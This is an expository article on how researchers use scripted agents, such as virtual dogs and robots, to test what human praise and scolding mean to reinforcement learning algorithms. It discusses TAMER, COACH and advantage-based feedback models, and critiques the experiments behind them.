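# Scripted agents in experiments on what human feedback means

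## Why fix an agent's behavior in advance

Human feedback is a person's response to a robot or computer program, such as praise, scolding, a rating or a frown, which a learning system can use to change what it does next. A scripted agent is a robot or program whose actions an experimenter has fixed beforehand, so the participant cannot change them. Researchers use scripted agents to test what feedback means because they already know what the agent did and how good its actions were, and can compare the person's response with both.

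The same word of praise can mean different things. Someone who says "good" to a robot that has just turned left may mean that left was the correct turn, or that it was wrong but less wrong than last time, or may only want the robot to keep trying. The learning system receives the same signal in each case, often just the number +1, so its designer has to choose how to interpret it. That choice is called a feedback model. It is an assumption, usually written as a formula, about how a person's feedback depends on the agent's behavior and the person's goals.

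### The vocabulary, on a small grid

The formulas take their terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. For example, suppose a robot is on a grid of squares with the goal two squares to its right, and the task ends when it reaches the goal. The reward function is the rule that assigns points, here −1 for each step. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing a step on each square. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end, so walking straight from the start to the goal has a return of −2.

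The value function V(s) is the expected return from square s if the robot follows its policy. A second value function, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the robot first takes step a from s, whatever its policy would have chosen, and then follows the policy. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much higher the expected return is when the robot takes step a first than when it follows its policy from the start.

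Suppose the robot steps up instead of right. The goal is now three steps away, and if the robot walks the rest directly, it loses four points in total, so Q for the upward step is −4. Whether −4 is good or bad depends on how the robot usually behaves.

| Usual route from the start | V at the start | Q of the upward step | Advantage of the upward step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-step loop | −6 | −4 | +2 |
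| Up, then directly to the goal | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Straight to the goal | −2 | −4 | −2 |

In every row, the reward for the step itself is −1 and its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible decision, is 2. Only the advantage changes sign. A trainer whose praise tracked the advantage would praise the first robot and scold the third for an identical move. A system that took praise to mean "this step is correct" would wrongly conclude that the first robot's move was correct.

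The same choice of reading arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of chatbot training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model, which predicts what people prefer. Third, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. If the developers misread the preferences at the second step, the third step optimizes the language model for that misreading.

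### Rival readings of the same signal

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) compares several ways designers have built algorithms to interpret evaluative feedback, meaning deliberate judgments such as praise or a slider position. Some algorithms treat feedback as a label on the policy, so "right" means that the action was the best available. One of these, Advise, allows for mistakes by assuming that the trainer labels correctly with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the agent gives it the weight C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). If C is 0.8 and Δ is 2, the weight is about 0.94.

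TAMER, an early and widely used method, treats feedback as a judgment of recent actions. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before giving feedback. On this view, the agent does not need to add up future feedback the way an ordinary reinforcement learner adds up future reward. It learns to predict the feedback each action would receive and takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would change the feedback that the same action receives over time.

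In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) proposed reading feedback as the advantage instead, and built a case in which the two readings lead to different behavior. They used many rapid rewards to train a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and also trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted feedback for staying below that for moving. Under the advantage reading, any reward for staying strengthens staying. The researchers designed this scenario to expose the fault, so it doesn't show how often ordinary trainers would encounter it.

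Simulation can't settle which reading is right either. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, MacGlashan's group found with synthetic feedback that whether these algorithms converge depends critically on whether the feedback is of the kind they assume. Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati (2009), in *The Oz of Wizard*, defend replacing the person with a simulation when the model of the human is rigorous. But here the kind of feedback real people give is unknown, so researchers have to observe them.

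### The puzzle of Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), eighteen participants played a video game in which they trained Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake by fetching flour and eggs, mixing them in a bowl, filling a tray and putting it in the oven. They could not give her commands. They could only send a reward between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions called these messages feedback.

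Many participants used object rewards for something other than commenting on what Sophie had just done. Such comments should concern the object she last used, but for eight of the eighteen participants, fewer than half of object rewards did. Fifteen participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. She had achieved nothing with the object at that point, so the only sensible interpretation is "pick this up next". Sophie's algorithm could not interpret these rewards that way and credited them to the current situation like any other reward.

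The interface may have encouraged this, since clicking on a bowl is an obvious way to point at it. The result is still a problem for every reading above, because they all take praise to be about something the agent has already done. It is less clear why nearly 70 percent of rewards were positive, and why most participants gave mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were encouraging her, or that they gave up on negative rewards because she showed no immediate reaction and seemed to ignore them. Their data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

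### What a live learner confounds

Part of the problem is that Sophie was a live learner, an agent that changes in response to the participant's feedback. A trainer who praised early saw a different sequence of kitchen moves from one who held back. In effect, each of the eighteen participants judged a different robot, partly shaped by their own feedback.

With a live learner, the agent's improvement, the trainer's fatigue and the trainer's growing understanding of the agent all advance together, so a change in the amount of feedback could come from any of them. Thomaz and colleagues expected feedback to fall as people got used to the task, but found that the ratio of rewards to actions rose over the first three quarters of training, which they attributed to participants realizing that their feedback worked. MacGlashan and colleagues cite other studies in which trainers gave less feedback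 over time, and note that two explanations fit equally well: trainers praise a good action less once the agent has adopted it, or trainers get tired. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that active teaching mixes observation with interaction, because a teacher's expectations shape the feedback, which in turn shapes the behavior being observed.

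It helps to write the relation down. Let f be a person's feedback at some moment, and suppose

f = F(a, h, g) + e,

where a is the agent's action, h is the history the person has seen, g is the goal the person has in mind, and e covers everything else about the person, such as generosity or a slow finger. The researcher wants to know F. With a live learner, f changes the policy, the policy produces the next a, and that action joins the next h. A generous trainer's e thus leaks into the later actions and histories, and comparing trainers no longer isolates anything.

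When an agent follows a script, people's feedback can't change its actions or its history. The experimenter can then vary the history, the action or the person's goal while holding the other two fixed. To vary the history, the experimenter can give two groups the same instructions and show them the same action after different histories. If people are assigned to the groups at random, differences in how generous they are average out, and a difference in feedback comes from the history. The experimenter can also vary the action after an identical history, or show the same recording to people who have been given different goals.

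A script fixes only the agent's side of the history. The participant also remembers giving feedback and seeing what came of it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats feedback as conditional on the person's state, including knowledge and exhaustion, as well as on the interface and the agent. In Sophie's Kitchen, the agent's algorithm treated object rewards exactly like general ones, and many participants tried object rewards, decided that they "did not seem to be working" and stopped using them. No feedback changes what a scripted agent does, and participants can notice this, which is a reason to keep scripts short.

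### From recorded clips to live learners

Recorded clips give the tightest control. Hilpert and colleagues trained two simulated robots to completion, rendered their behavior from saved stages of training, and cut each video into early, middle and late thirds. Thirty-four people watched the same six clips and imagined themselves as teachers, but could not intervene.

People might give different feedback if they believe the agent isn't learning from it. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this with agents learning to play Tetris in *How humans teach agents* (2012). They told 27 participants that the agent would learn from their feedback and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. In fact, a TAMER agent was learning from everyone. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they gave feedback or in how well the resulting agents played, and the data favored "no difference" by odds of more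 than four to one on both measures. This gives some support for using clips, but both measures are coarse, and the two groups could have pressed the button equally often while meaning different things by it.

A pre-programmed agent follows a fixed sequence of moves, but the session still looks like teaching because the participant gives feedback after each move and may believe that it affects what the agent does. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person runs a system that participants take to be autonomous, so its behavior is only as consistent as the operator keeps it. Agents that learn live from the feedback give the most realistic exchange but the least control over what each participant sees.

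Knox, Glass and colleagues used an intermediate design in a second Tetris experiment. They programmed some agents to choose worse moves whenever their trainer's feedback became less frequent. They paired each with another agent whose worse moves followed the first trainer's feedback record instead of its own trainer's. Both agents kept learning, but only the first played worse in response to its own trainer, so the comparison could separate the effect of an agent reacting to neglect from the effect of bad play alone. The researchers describe the general tradeoff as more controlled conditions "at the potential cost of less authentic interactions".

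### Where the known answer comes from

Fixing an agent's behavior in advance lets an experimenter compare how different people respond to the same behavior. To check their feedback against a ground truth, the experimenter must also know the behavior's quality, reward or correctness.

With a script, the experimenter knows in advance which step is an error, such as a wrong turn planned for the fourth step, but not whether the participant will notice it and agree that it is an error. In Hilpert and colleagues' preliminary interviews, some viewers thought the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although nothing in its reward function concerned safety. A participant who believed this might approve of a detour that the experimenter had scripted as a mistake. Participants may also respond to what they think the study is for, a problem that psychologists call demand characteristics.

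Teaching participants the intended goal makes them more likely to judge by it, but it can also change how they judge. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, translated the rewards of a delivery game into dollars and let people play practice rounds that each taught one or two rules. They then tested comprehension and discarded the data of those who scored poorly, along with anyone who preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it. Fifty participants remained. This filter makes it more likely that they judged by the intended goal, but it also selects people who took to the designers' view of the task. *Models of human preference* raises the possibility that training or the interface could push people toward judging decisions or toward judging outcomes, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025)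 deliberately trains people to follow a chosen feedback model. An experimenter who wants to discover how people judge therefore has to teach the goal without training them to judge in a particular way.

Paying participants according to an agent's results can make them care about its goal as well as know it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, told viewers that their pay would be proportional to the earnings of a simulated taxi, which then followed a predefined and deliberately imperfect course. Each pickup or crash had a known cash value to the viewer, whose face was being recorded. This suits implicit feedback, meaning reactions such as facial expressions that people do not intend as messages, because viewers do not have to be told to judge anything. Payment fixes what an event is worth but not what the viewer expects,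 which may affect the reaction just as much. A viewer may wince at the first crash and shrug at a later one that costs the same. Cui and colleagues name changing expectations as a likely influence on reactions but leave them out of their model.

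## The same step, praised or scolded: virtual dogs with different pasts

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on an agent's past. They asked people to judge the same step by a virtual dog after three different histories. Participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, were asked to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green ones. The researchers had programmed every step of the dog's route, so participants could not change it.

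### Three routes and a slider

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), a doctoral thesis by one of the experimenters, describes the grid, which had two rows of five squares. The dog started on the second square of the bottom row. The two squares to its right were green, and the last square in the row was the yellow goal. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares and reached the goal in three steps. A "good" dog went up, along the top row and down to the goal in five steps. An "alright" dog first stepped left into the corner, then went up and around in a total of seven steps.

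Each participant watched three walks, or episodes. In the first two, the dog took the bad, the alright or the good route, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the alright route. After each step, participants moved a slider from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero. The labels on one side represented praise and treats, and those on the other represented scolding and a mild electric shock.

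The test was the dog's first step in the third episode, which was to the left. All participants saw the same move from the same square, so if feedback depended only on the action, the three groups should have given similar feedback.

| Route in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
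| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

Participants tended to praise the step after a bad history and scold it after the other two. The evidence for praise is weaker because it comes from a one-sided test, which counts only deviations in the predicted direction. A two-sided test with the same Z would have given a p-value of about 0.09. Participants in the bad-history group also disagreed with each other. At least half gave 24 or more, but the mean was 9.8, so others must have scolded the dog. There is stronger evidence for a difference between groups, since feedback after the bad history differed from feedback after each of the others at p < 0.01, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. The alright and good groups did not differ detectably.

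Neither the paper nor Wang's account of the experiment gives the number of participants, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If Z is close to the mean divided by its standard error, the groups had about 15, 18 and 20 people. The test uses ranks instead of means, so these numbers could be off by several people, but the experiment was probably small. The effect was large, though. The means of the bad and alright groups are 28 points apart, which is more than a standard deviation.

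### What the advantage function predicts

MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback as the advantage, Q − V. Written out in full, V is

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(s, a) Q^π(s, a).

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in situation s, so V is the average of the Q values, weighted by these probabilities. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, because V then equals that action's Q value. Once the agent behaves optimally, no action has a positive advantage, which would also explain why praise fades after repeated success.

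The experiment did not assign points to the dog's moves, so some made-up values are needed to work out a prediction. Suppose each step costs 1 point and each green square costs another 5. The bad route is then worth −13, the alright route −7 and the good route −5. Suppose also that a dog that has stepped left always finishes by going around the top, so that Q for the left step is −7. Its advantage is

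- −7 − (−13) = +6 after the bad history,
- −7 − (−7) = 0 after the alright history,
- −7 − (−5) = −2 after the good history.

The formula's signs match the data after the bad and good histories. For the alright group, the formula predicts feedback near zero, but the actual feedback was clearly negative and had the lowest mean of the three groups. Different point values would not fix this mismatch, because Q and V describe the same route in this group and always cancel.

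The data therefore give stronger support to the claim that feedback depends on history than to the advantage formula. People may also compare a step with the best one available. Stepping left wastes two moves whatever the dog did before, which would explain the scolding in the alright and good groups. This comparison would not explain the praise after a bad history, so people would still have to give improvement some weight. A model that combined the two comparisons could fit all three groups, but fitting only three averages would be a weak test of it.

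People in the alright group may also have been punishing the dog for failing to learn, because the script had already made them judge this same left step twice and the dog was repeating it even if they had scolded it both times. On this account, they compared the step with what they thought they had taught the dog. The advantage formula could accommodate this, since MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers can't look inside an agent and have to estimate its policy from its actions. But if π stands for the policy the trainer believes the dog is following, the formula makes no testable prediction until an experimenter measures that belief. Wang accepts that the advantage function cannot represent human feedback perfectly.

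Later accounts often state the result more strongly. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that change an agent's rewards during training, MacGlashan and colleagues showed that trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current competence, and an advantage represents such feedback better than a reward does. The experiment tested only one kind of improvement, from walking on the green squares to taking a needlessly long route around them.

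### Told that the dog was bad

The main weakness of the design is that the researchers also described the dog in words. They told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples before the session. The paper is somewhat unclear about whether each participant learned which label applied to their own dog. Wang's account suggests they did, since it describes the first two episodes as repeating the behavior the researchers had already told participants about.

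So the label and the observed behavior always went together. Wang compares the effect to school grades. A B may delight a student who usually gets Cs and disappoint one who is used to an A+. But a teacher who had only heard that a student was weak, and had seen none of the student's earlier work, might praise the B just as warmly. Similarly, participants may have praised the left step because they had watched the dog walk through the green squares twice, or because someone had told them it was a bad dog. They could also have guessed from the label what answer the researchers expected, which is an example of demand characteristics.

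Two additional sets of groups would separate these explanations. One set would watch the three histories without any labels. If people still praised the left step after two bad walks, the observed behavior alone would be enough to produce the effect. The other set would hear the labels but see only the final episode. If people told the dog was "bad" gave more praise than those told it was "good", the labels alone would be enough. An experimenter could also fully cross labels with histories, for example by introducing a dog as "good" and then showing it walk through the green squares. Some participants would probably stop believing the instructions, though.

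The histories also differed in length. Before the critical step, people in the bad group had used the slider 6 times, those in the good group 10 times and those in the alright group 14 times. If the dog waited in place for a few moves on the shorter routes, the groups could give equal numbers of responses, but the dog's behavior would be stranger. A simpler check would be to have the dog switch from one bad route to another equally bad one. If people praised that switch, they would be rewarding change, or apparent obedience, rather than improvement.

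In either case, the same step received different feedback because people believed different things about the dog, so the assumption that feedback depends only on the action is still false. The labels do matter for applying the result, because someone who trains a robot at home gets no description of its past performance and has to work that out by watching it.

### COACH puts the person in the critic's place

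MacGlashan and colleagues used their result to build a learning algorithm called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. An ordinary actor-critic program has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. That estimate is, on average, the advantage. If people's feedback already resembles the advantage, the program can use that feedback in place of a critic.

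After each action, COACH changes the numbers θ that determine its policy by

Δθ = α · f · ∇_θ π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here f is the feedback and α sets the size of the change. Moving θ in the direction of the gradient ∇_θ π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and zero feedback leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions having more chances to receive feedback.

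In the researchers' simulations, each action had a preference score, and a higher score made the agent more likely to choose it. COACH's rule changed the chosen action's score by α · f · (1 − π(s, a)). With α = 0.05 and feedback of +1, an action the agent takes 20 percent of the time gains 0.04, while one it takes 80 percent of the time gains 0.01. Praise always makes the action more likely, so COACH avoids the fault that made a TAMER robot drive forward after its trainer had praised it for staying still.

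On average, COACH's updates improve the policy as long as feedback equals Q minus some amount that is the same for every action in that situation, so feedback doesn't have to equal the advantage. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so the effects of adding a constant to all the feedback cancel out. Despite the awkward result in the alright group, those participants' feedback would therefore still be suitable for COACH if they would have marked down every first step by the same amount. The dog experiment can't be used to check this, because no group judged more than one first step in the third episode. A better test would show people who had seen the same history a step left, up and right, and compare the differences in their feedback with the differences in Q.

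The word "convergent" also needs some qualification. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on a poor policy when trainers send one-step rewards or right-or-wrong labels, because it ignores the discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In their example, going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only if 4 + 10γ is more than 10, which requires γ to be above 0.6, but COACH goes left regardless. They added the missing factor and proved that the new version, E-COACH, converges for one-step rewards, right-or-wrong labels and advantages. The proofs treat each kind of feedback separately, so they don't cover a trainer who mixes them, as people in the dog experiment may have done.

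### The robot demonstration

MacGlashan and colleagues then compared COACH with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose a new movement every 33 milliseconds, faster than a person can react, so the program applied each signal to the robot's action from six decisions earlier, a delay of about 0.2 seconds. The program also kept an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that lets one signal affect several of them. For feedback of +1 or −1, the record lost half its strength in about half a second. For a special +4 reward, this took almost four minutes, so a single press could reinforce a long sequence of actions.

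COACH learned all five behaviors the trainer tried to teach, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three: following a ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when far away but backing off when near. It failed at going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder because it lost part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. It also failed when the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole journey with +4, because TAMER has no way to reinforce such a long history.

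This demonstration provides little evidence about how people naturally give feedback. The only trainer was a coauthor of the paper, who deliberately gave less praise as a behavior improved and used rewards of different sizes. COACH was designed to handle those strategies. The paper's simulations show how much the trainer's strategy can matter. When the simulated trainer gave feedback equal to the advantage, TAMER failed to improve in 29 percent of runs. When the trainer simply rewarded correct actions, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

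Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks and trained agents in Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. Their trainers could send only −1, 0 or +1. Each signal could show whether an action was better or worse than usual but not by how much, while the advantage function describes both.

### Feedback that drifts while the behavior stays the same

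People's feedback may also change during a session for reasons unrelated to the agent. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured this with recordings of a robot arm trying to press a button. Ninety crowdworkers each judged 200 three-second clips, each showing one movement. Half of the workers rated the clips "good" or "bad", and the other half scored them from 0 to 10. The researchers did not tell the workers that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred in the same order.

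The robot's behavior was fixed, so a model based only on its actions and policy predicts no systematic change in feedback between the two halves. Even so, 15 of the 45 people in the good-or-bad group and 27 of the 45 who gave scores gave significantly different feedback in the second half. Average feedback rose for 48 of the 90 participants, fell for 26 and stayed about the same for 16. Participants knew more about the robot by the second half, and some may have revised their view of what it could do. If the agent were learning, a researcher could easily mistake changes like these for responses to its progress.

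People repeated their earlier judgment 76 percent of the time when choosing between good and bad, but only 25 percent when scoring from 0 to 10. Agreement on scores rose to 78 percent when Yu and colleagues counted any answer within two points as a match, though someone picking scores at random would meet that standard about 40 percent of the time. On average, a participant's scores also differed significantly from those of 37 of the other 44 participants. These differences between people make it hard to tell from an experiment as small as the one with the dogs whether an alright or a good history leads to harsher feedback.

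Yu and colleagues also checked how closely feedback followed the advantage, and found no significant difference between feedback given as scores and feedback given as good-or-bad judgments. Because this check compares two ways of collecting feedback, it does not test whether the advantage predicts feedback better than other models do.

More recent work mostly assumes that people's standards shift and designs algorithms to cope with this. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) proposes that people first reward an agent for trying and later expect it to pursue the goal. As evidence, it plots moments from three games so that similar-looking ones are close together, and shows that similar moments often received different feedback, most clearly in two of the games. But the agents were learning during these sessions, so their behavior was not fixed, and feedback that was inconsistent throughout could produce the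 same plots without any shift in standards. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) changes the rating scale itself as training proceeds. Early on, the scale offers finer distinctions among poor performances, a design choice based on earlier research on how people adjust their internal standards over time. The agent is again learning, so any change in the ratings could come from the person, the agent or the new scale.

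## Praise as a message about correctness, not a reward to collect

The virtual dogs with different pasts helped to show what people compare a step with when they judge it. A separate question is what people expect the learner to do with the judgment. Someone who gives a dog a biscuit may expect the dog to come back for more, or to conclude that it did the right thing.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an invented student, Allen, who writes short, clear sentences because his mentor praises them. He keeps writing this way after the mentor stops reading his work. If praise were only a reward to collect, Allen would stop when the praise ended, just as an animal abandons a path that no longer leads to honey. Ho and colleagues argue that he treats the praise as information about good writing.

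Two further papers tested which of these uses people have in mind when they teach. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported two experiments with scripted dogs. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzed both experiments and added others, some with live learners.

### Two learners and a loop

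The task takes place on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and its house is at the top right. The four tiles in the bottom right corner are a garden. The teacher wants the dog to go up, up, right and right, along a path and into the house.

A reward-maximizing learner treats feedback as points. If f_t is the feedback after step t, the value of step a_t from tile s_t is

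Q(s_t, a_t) = f_t + max_π [γ f_{t+1} + γ² f_{t+2} + …].

This is the usual Q function with the teacher's feedback in place of the task's reward, assuming the learner follows the best possible policy π from then on. Again, γ is the discount factor. The learner takes the step with the highest Q.

An inferring learner works out which policy the teacher probably wants. For each candidate target policy π*, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate

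P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × Π_i P(f_i | s_i, a_i, π*),

where h is the history of steps and feedback. In the version that Ho and colleagues programmed, feedback ranges from −1 to 1. Feedback of f after a step multiplies the odds in favor of policies that include that step by e^(2f). Praise of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds by 2.7, a treat worth 1 multiplies them by 7.4, and feedback of zero changes nothing. The learner then takes the step that is most likely to be correct.

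When the task is a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, both learners do the same thing, but they can differ when the dog can walk in a circle. A positive reward cycle is a route that returns to its starting point and earns more reward than punishment along the way. The table follows one such route for two teachers. One praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one. The other gives a large reward for reaching the house, and otherwise only punishes the dog for entering the garden or going backward along the path.

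| Step | Feedback on each step's correctness | Reward only at the house |
|---|---|---|
| Up, along the path | +0.5 | 0 |
| Up, along the path | +0.5 | 0 |
| Right, along the path | +0.5 | 0 |
| Down, into the garden | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Down, within the garden | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden to the start | +0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **+1.0** | **−1.0** |

An inferring learner can work out exactly where to go from the feedback in the middle column, but a reward-maximizing learner gains a point with every lap. If the teacher gives a treat worth 1 point for entering the house, the direct route earns 2.5 points and ends the session. A learner that does not discount future rewards therefore does better by doing more laps before it enters the house.

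The advantage of circling depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 17 points and going straight home about 2.5. At γ = 0.9, the two are almost equal, at 2.04 and 2.08. A loop with a positive total therefore makes the teaching fail only if γ is high enough. Ho and colleagues' formal proof uses a stricter definition, under which the loop must be worth more than the target route. Then, as long as the teacher's feedback stays the same, a reward-maximizing learner that eventually finds the most valuable policy can't settle on the target.

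A teacher can remove the loop by praising the intermediate steps less or punishing the garden steps more. Ho and colleagues argue that people who leave such loops in place are not teaching as though the learner were maximizing rewards.

### Twenty-four dogs, one step each

In the first experiment, 39 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk trained a "school of 24 distinct dogs". Each dog had its own color and took only one step, and together they covered every possible step from every tile. Participants responded with a slider marked with a mild shock (−1), scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0), praise (0.5) and a few treats (1). Because no dog had any earlier behavior to judge, the responses showed how each person judged every step on the grid by itself.

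Feedback for the six steps in the table added up to +1.20 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.61. Ho and colleagues also examined four other loops, and 36 of the 39 participants gave feedback that added up to a positive total on at least one of the five. The average feedback over all steps was −0.03, so general generosity doesn't explain these positive totals.

Adding up slider positions assumes that a treat cancels out a shock. To avoid relying on that, the researchers asked participants which combinations they thought a dog would accept. Thirty-five said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. Participants were divided about one shock and one treat: 16 thought the dog would prefer the pair, 16 thought it would prefer nothing, and 7 thought it would not care. The count of 36 for loops through the garden uses each participant's own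 answers to these questions, so it is firmer evidence than the average of +1.20.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people use treats as incentives but words as messages, with 80 new participants. Half could give only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and half could give only verbal feedback, from harsh scolding to strong praise. Thirty-six of the 40 people in the physical group produced a positive loop, as did 35 of the 40 in the verbal group. Average feedback did not differ detectably between the groups either.

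These results count against the idea that people imagine a reward-maximizing dog that looks far ahead, but they fit a shortsighted one much better. If γ is zero, the dog considers only the next piece of feedback, so it has no reason to accept a scolding now for praise later. Feedback that marks each step as right or wrong would teach it the whole route. TAMER is shortsighted in much the same way. A participant who thinks dogs respond only to immediate feedback could therefore give the feedback in the middle column and still mean it as an incentive.

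The questions about combinations partly address this, since most participants thought a dog would put up with scolding that came before enough praise. But the answers don't show that participants also expected the dog to plan a trip through the garden to get that combination.

The loops are also a problem for MacGlashan and colleagues' proposal that feedback equals the advantage. Without discounting, the advantage of a step is the task's reward for that step plus the change in V from one tile to the next. The changes in V cancel out around a loop, leaving only the task's rewards. If every step again subtracts 1 point and every garden tile another 5, the advantages around the six-step loop add up to −16 for any fixed policy that eventually reaches the house.

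People's feedback added up to a positive number instead, and rescaling the slider can't make a negative total positive. People may have imagined a different policy for each of the 24 dogs, in which case the changes in V need not cancel. They may also have added a bonus that was the same for every step from a given tile. COACH still works with that kind of bonus, so the loops are stronger evidence against the formula than against the algorithm.

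### One dog that improves on schedule

A teacher might praise intermediate steps at first and withdraw the praise once the dog has learned them. To test whether people do this, Ho and colleagues had 37 participants train a single dog over eight "game days". The dog wandered for the first two days, made fewer errors over the next three, and walked the path perfectly on days six and seven. On day eight, it walked the six-step loop. All participants saw the same steps, whatever feedback they gave. The researchers told them that their bonus depended on how well the dog later performed alone, but paid everyone the full amount.

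Praise for the intermediate steps fell by about 0.03 per day. The loop on day eight still received +0.67 on average (confidence interval 0.31 to 1.06). Ho and colleagues (2015) report that 24 of the 37 participants gave the loop a positive total.

The experiment checked participants' beliefs in two ways. Afterward, participants rated how responsive the dog had been to their feedback, on a scale from 1 ("not responsive at all") to 5. Everyone chose a number above 1, and the average was 3.45. All 37 also rated their own training above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. They had just watched the dog improve, so taking some credit would have been natural. Asking how responsive the dog was could also have discouraged people from saying that it had ignored them.

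Participants also rated the dog's ability after each day. On average, each person's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the dog's programmed chance of choosing the best step. People had evidently paid attention, and they agreed with the experimenters about which behavior was good. But someone who knew that the dog was following a script could have given the same ratings, so the ratings are weak evidence about whether people thought they were teaching it.

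Ratings of day-to-day improvement tracked the script less well. The 2019 paper gives an average correlation of 0.44, while the 2015 paper gives 0.85 for the same experiment. The 2019 paper does not explain the difference.

### Thirteen days and a loop near zero

Two perfect days may be too few for people to stop praising the dog, so Ho and colleagues ran a longer version with 41 new participants. The dog improved over four days, walked perfectly for seven, took the six-step loop on day 12 and made errors again on day 13. This time, feedback on the loop totaled only +0.19 on average, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55).

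This seems to favor the incentive reading, because people ended up giving feedback that left a reward-maximizing dog little reason to circle. Ho and colleagues still prefer the message reading, for two reasons. First, correct steps still earned about 0.43 each on day 12, so other loops could have remained positive. Second, people who wanted to remove the loop could easily have cut praise until even mild punishment outweighed it.

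The most obvious other loop is a step forward along the path and a step back. If the forward step receives 0.43, the loop's total is positive unless the backward step receives −0.43 or lower. The dog took no backward steps along the path during its perfect days or on day 12, so the experiment does not show how people would have responded to one. In the check with physical and verbal scales, 55 of the 80 participants gave feedback with a positive total for a loop that stayed on the path. However, they were judging unfamiliar dogs and might have been harsher with a trained dog that turned around.

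The remaining praise might also have disappeared with more time. It was falling by about 0.05 per day, and at that rate it would have reached zero about nine days later.

The argument that people could easily have removed the loop is better supported. If the three correct steps at the start of the loop all earned the same, the published averages imply that the dog gained roughly 1.95 points from them in the eight-day version and 1.3 in the longer one, and lost about 1.3 and 1.1 points on the other three steps. The total fell because people praised the dog less, while punishment stayed about the same or became slightly milder. People who were trying to remove the loop would probably have punished the garden steps more.

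The script gave participants no reason to try, which weakens this argument. The dog had never exploited the loop before day 12, so they had nothing to correct. A script in which the dog circled day after day would have been a better test, though participants might then have stopped believing that the dog was learning.

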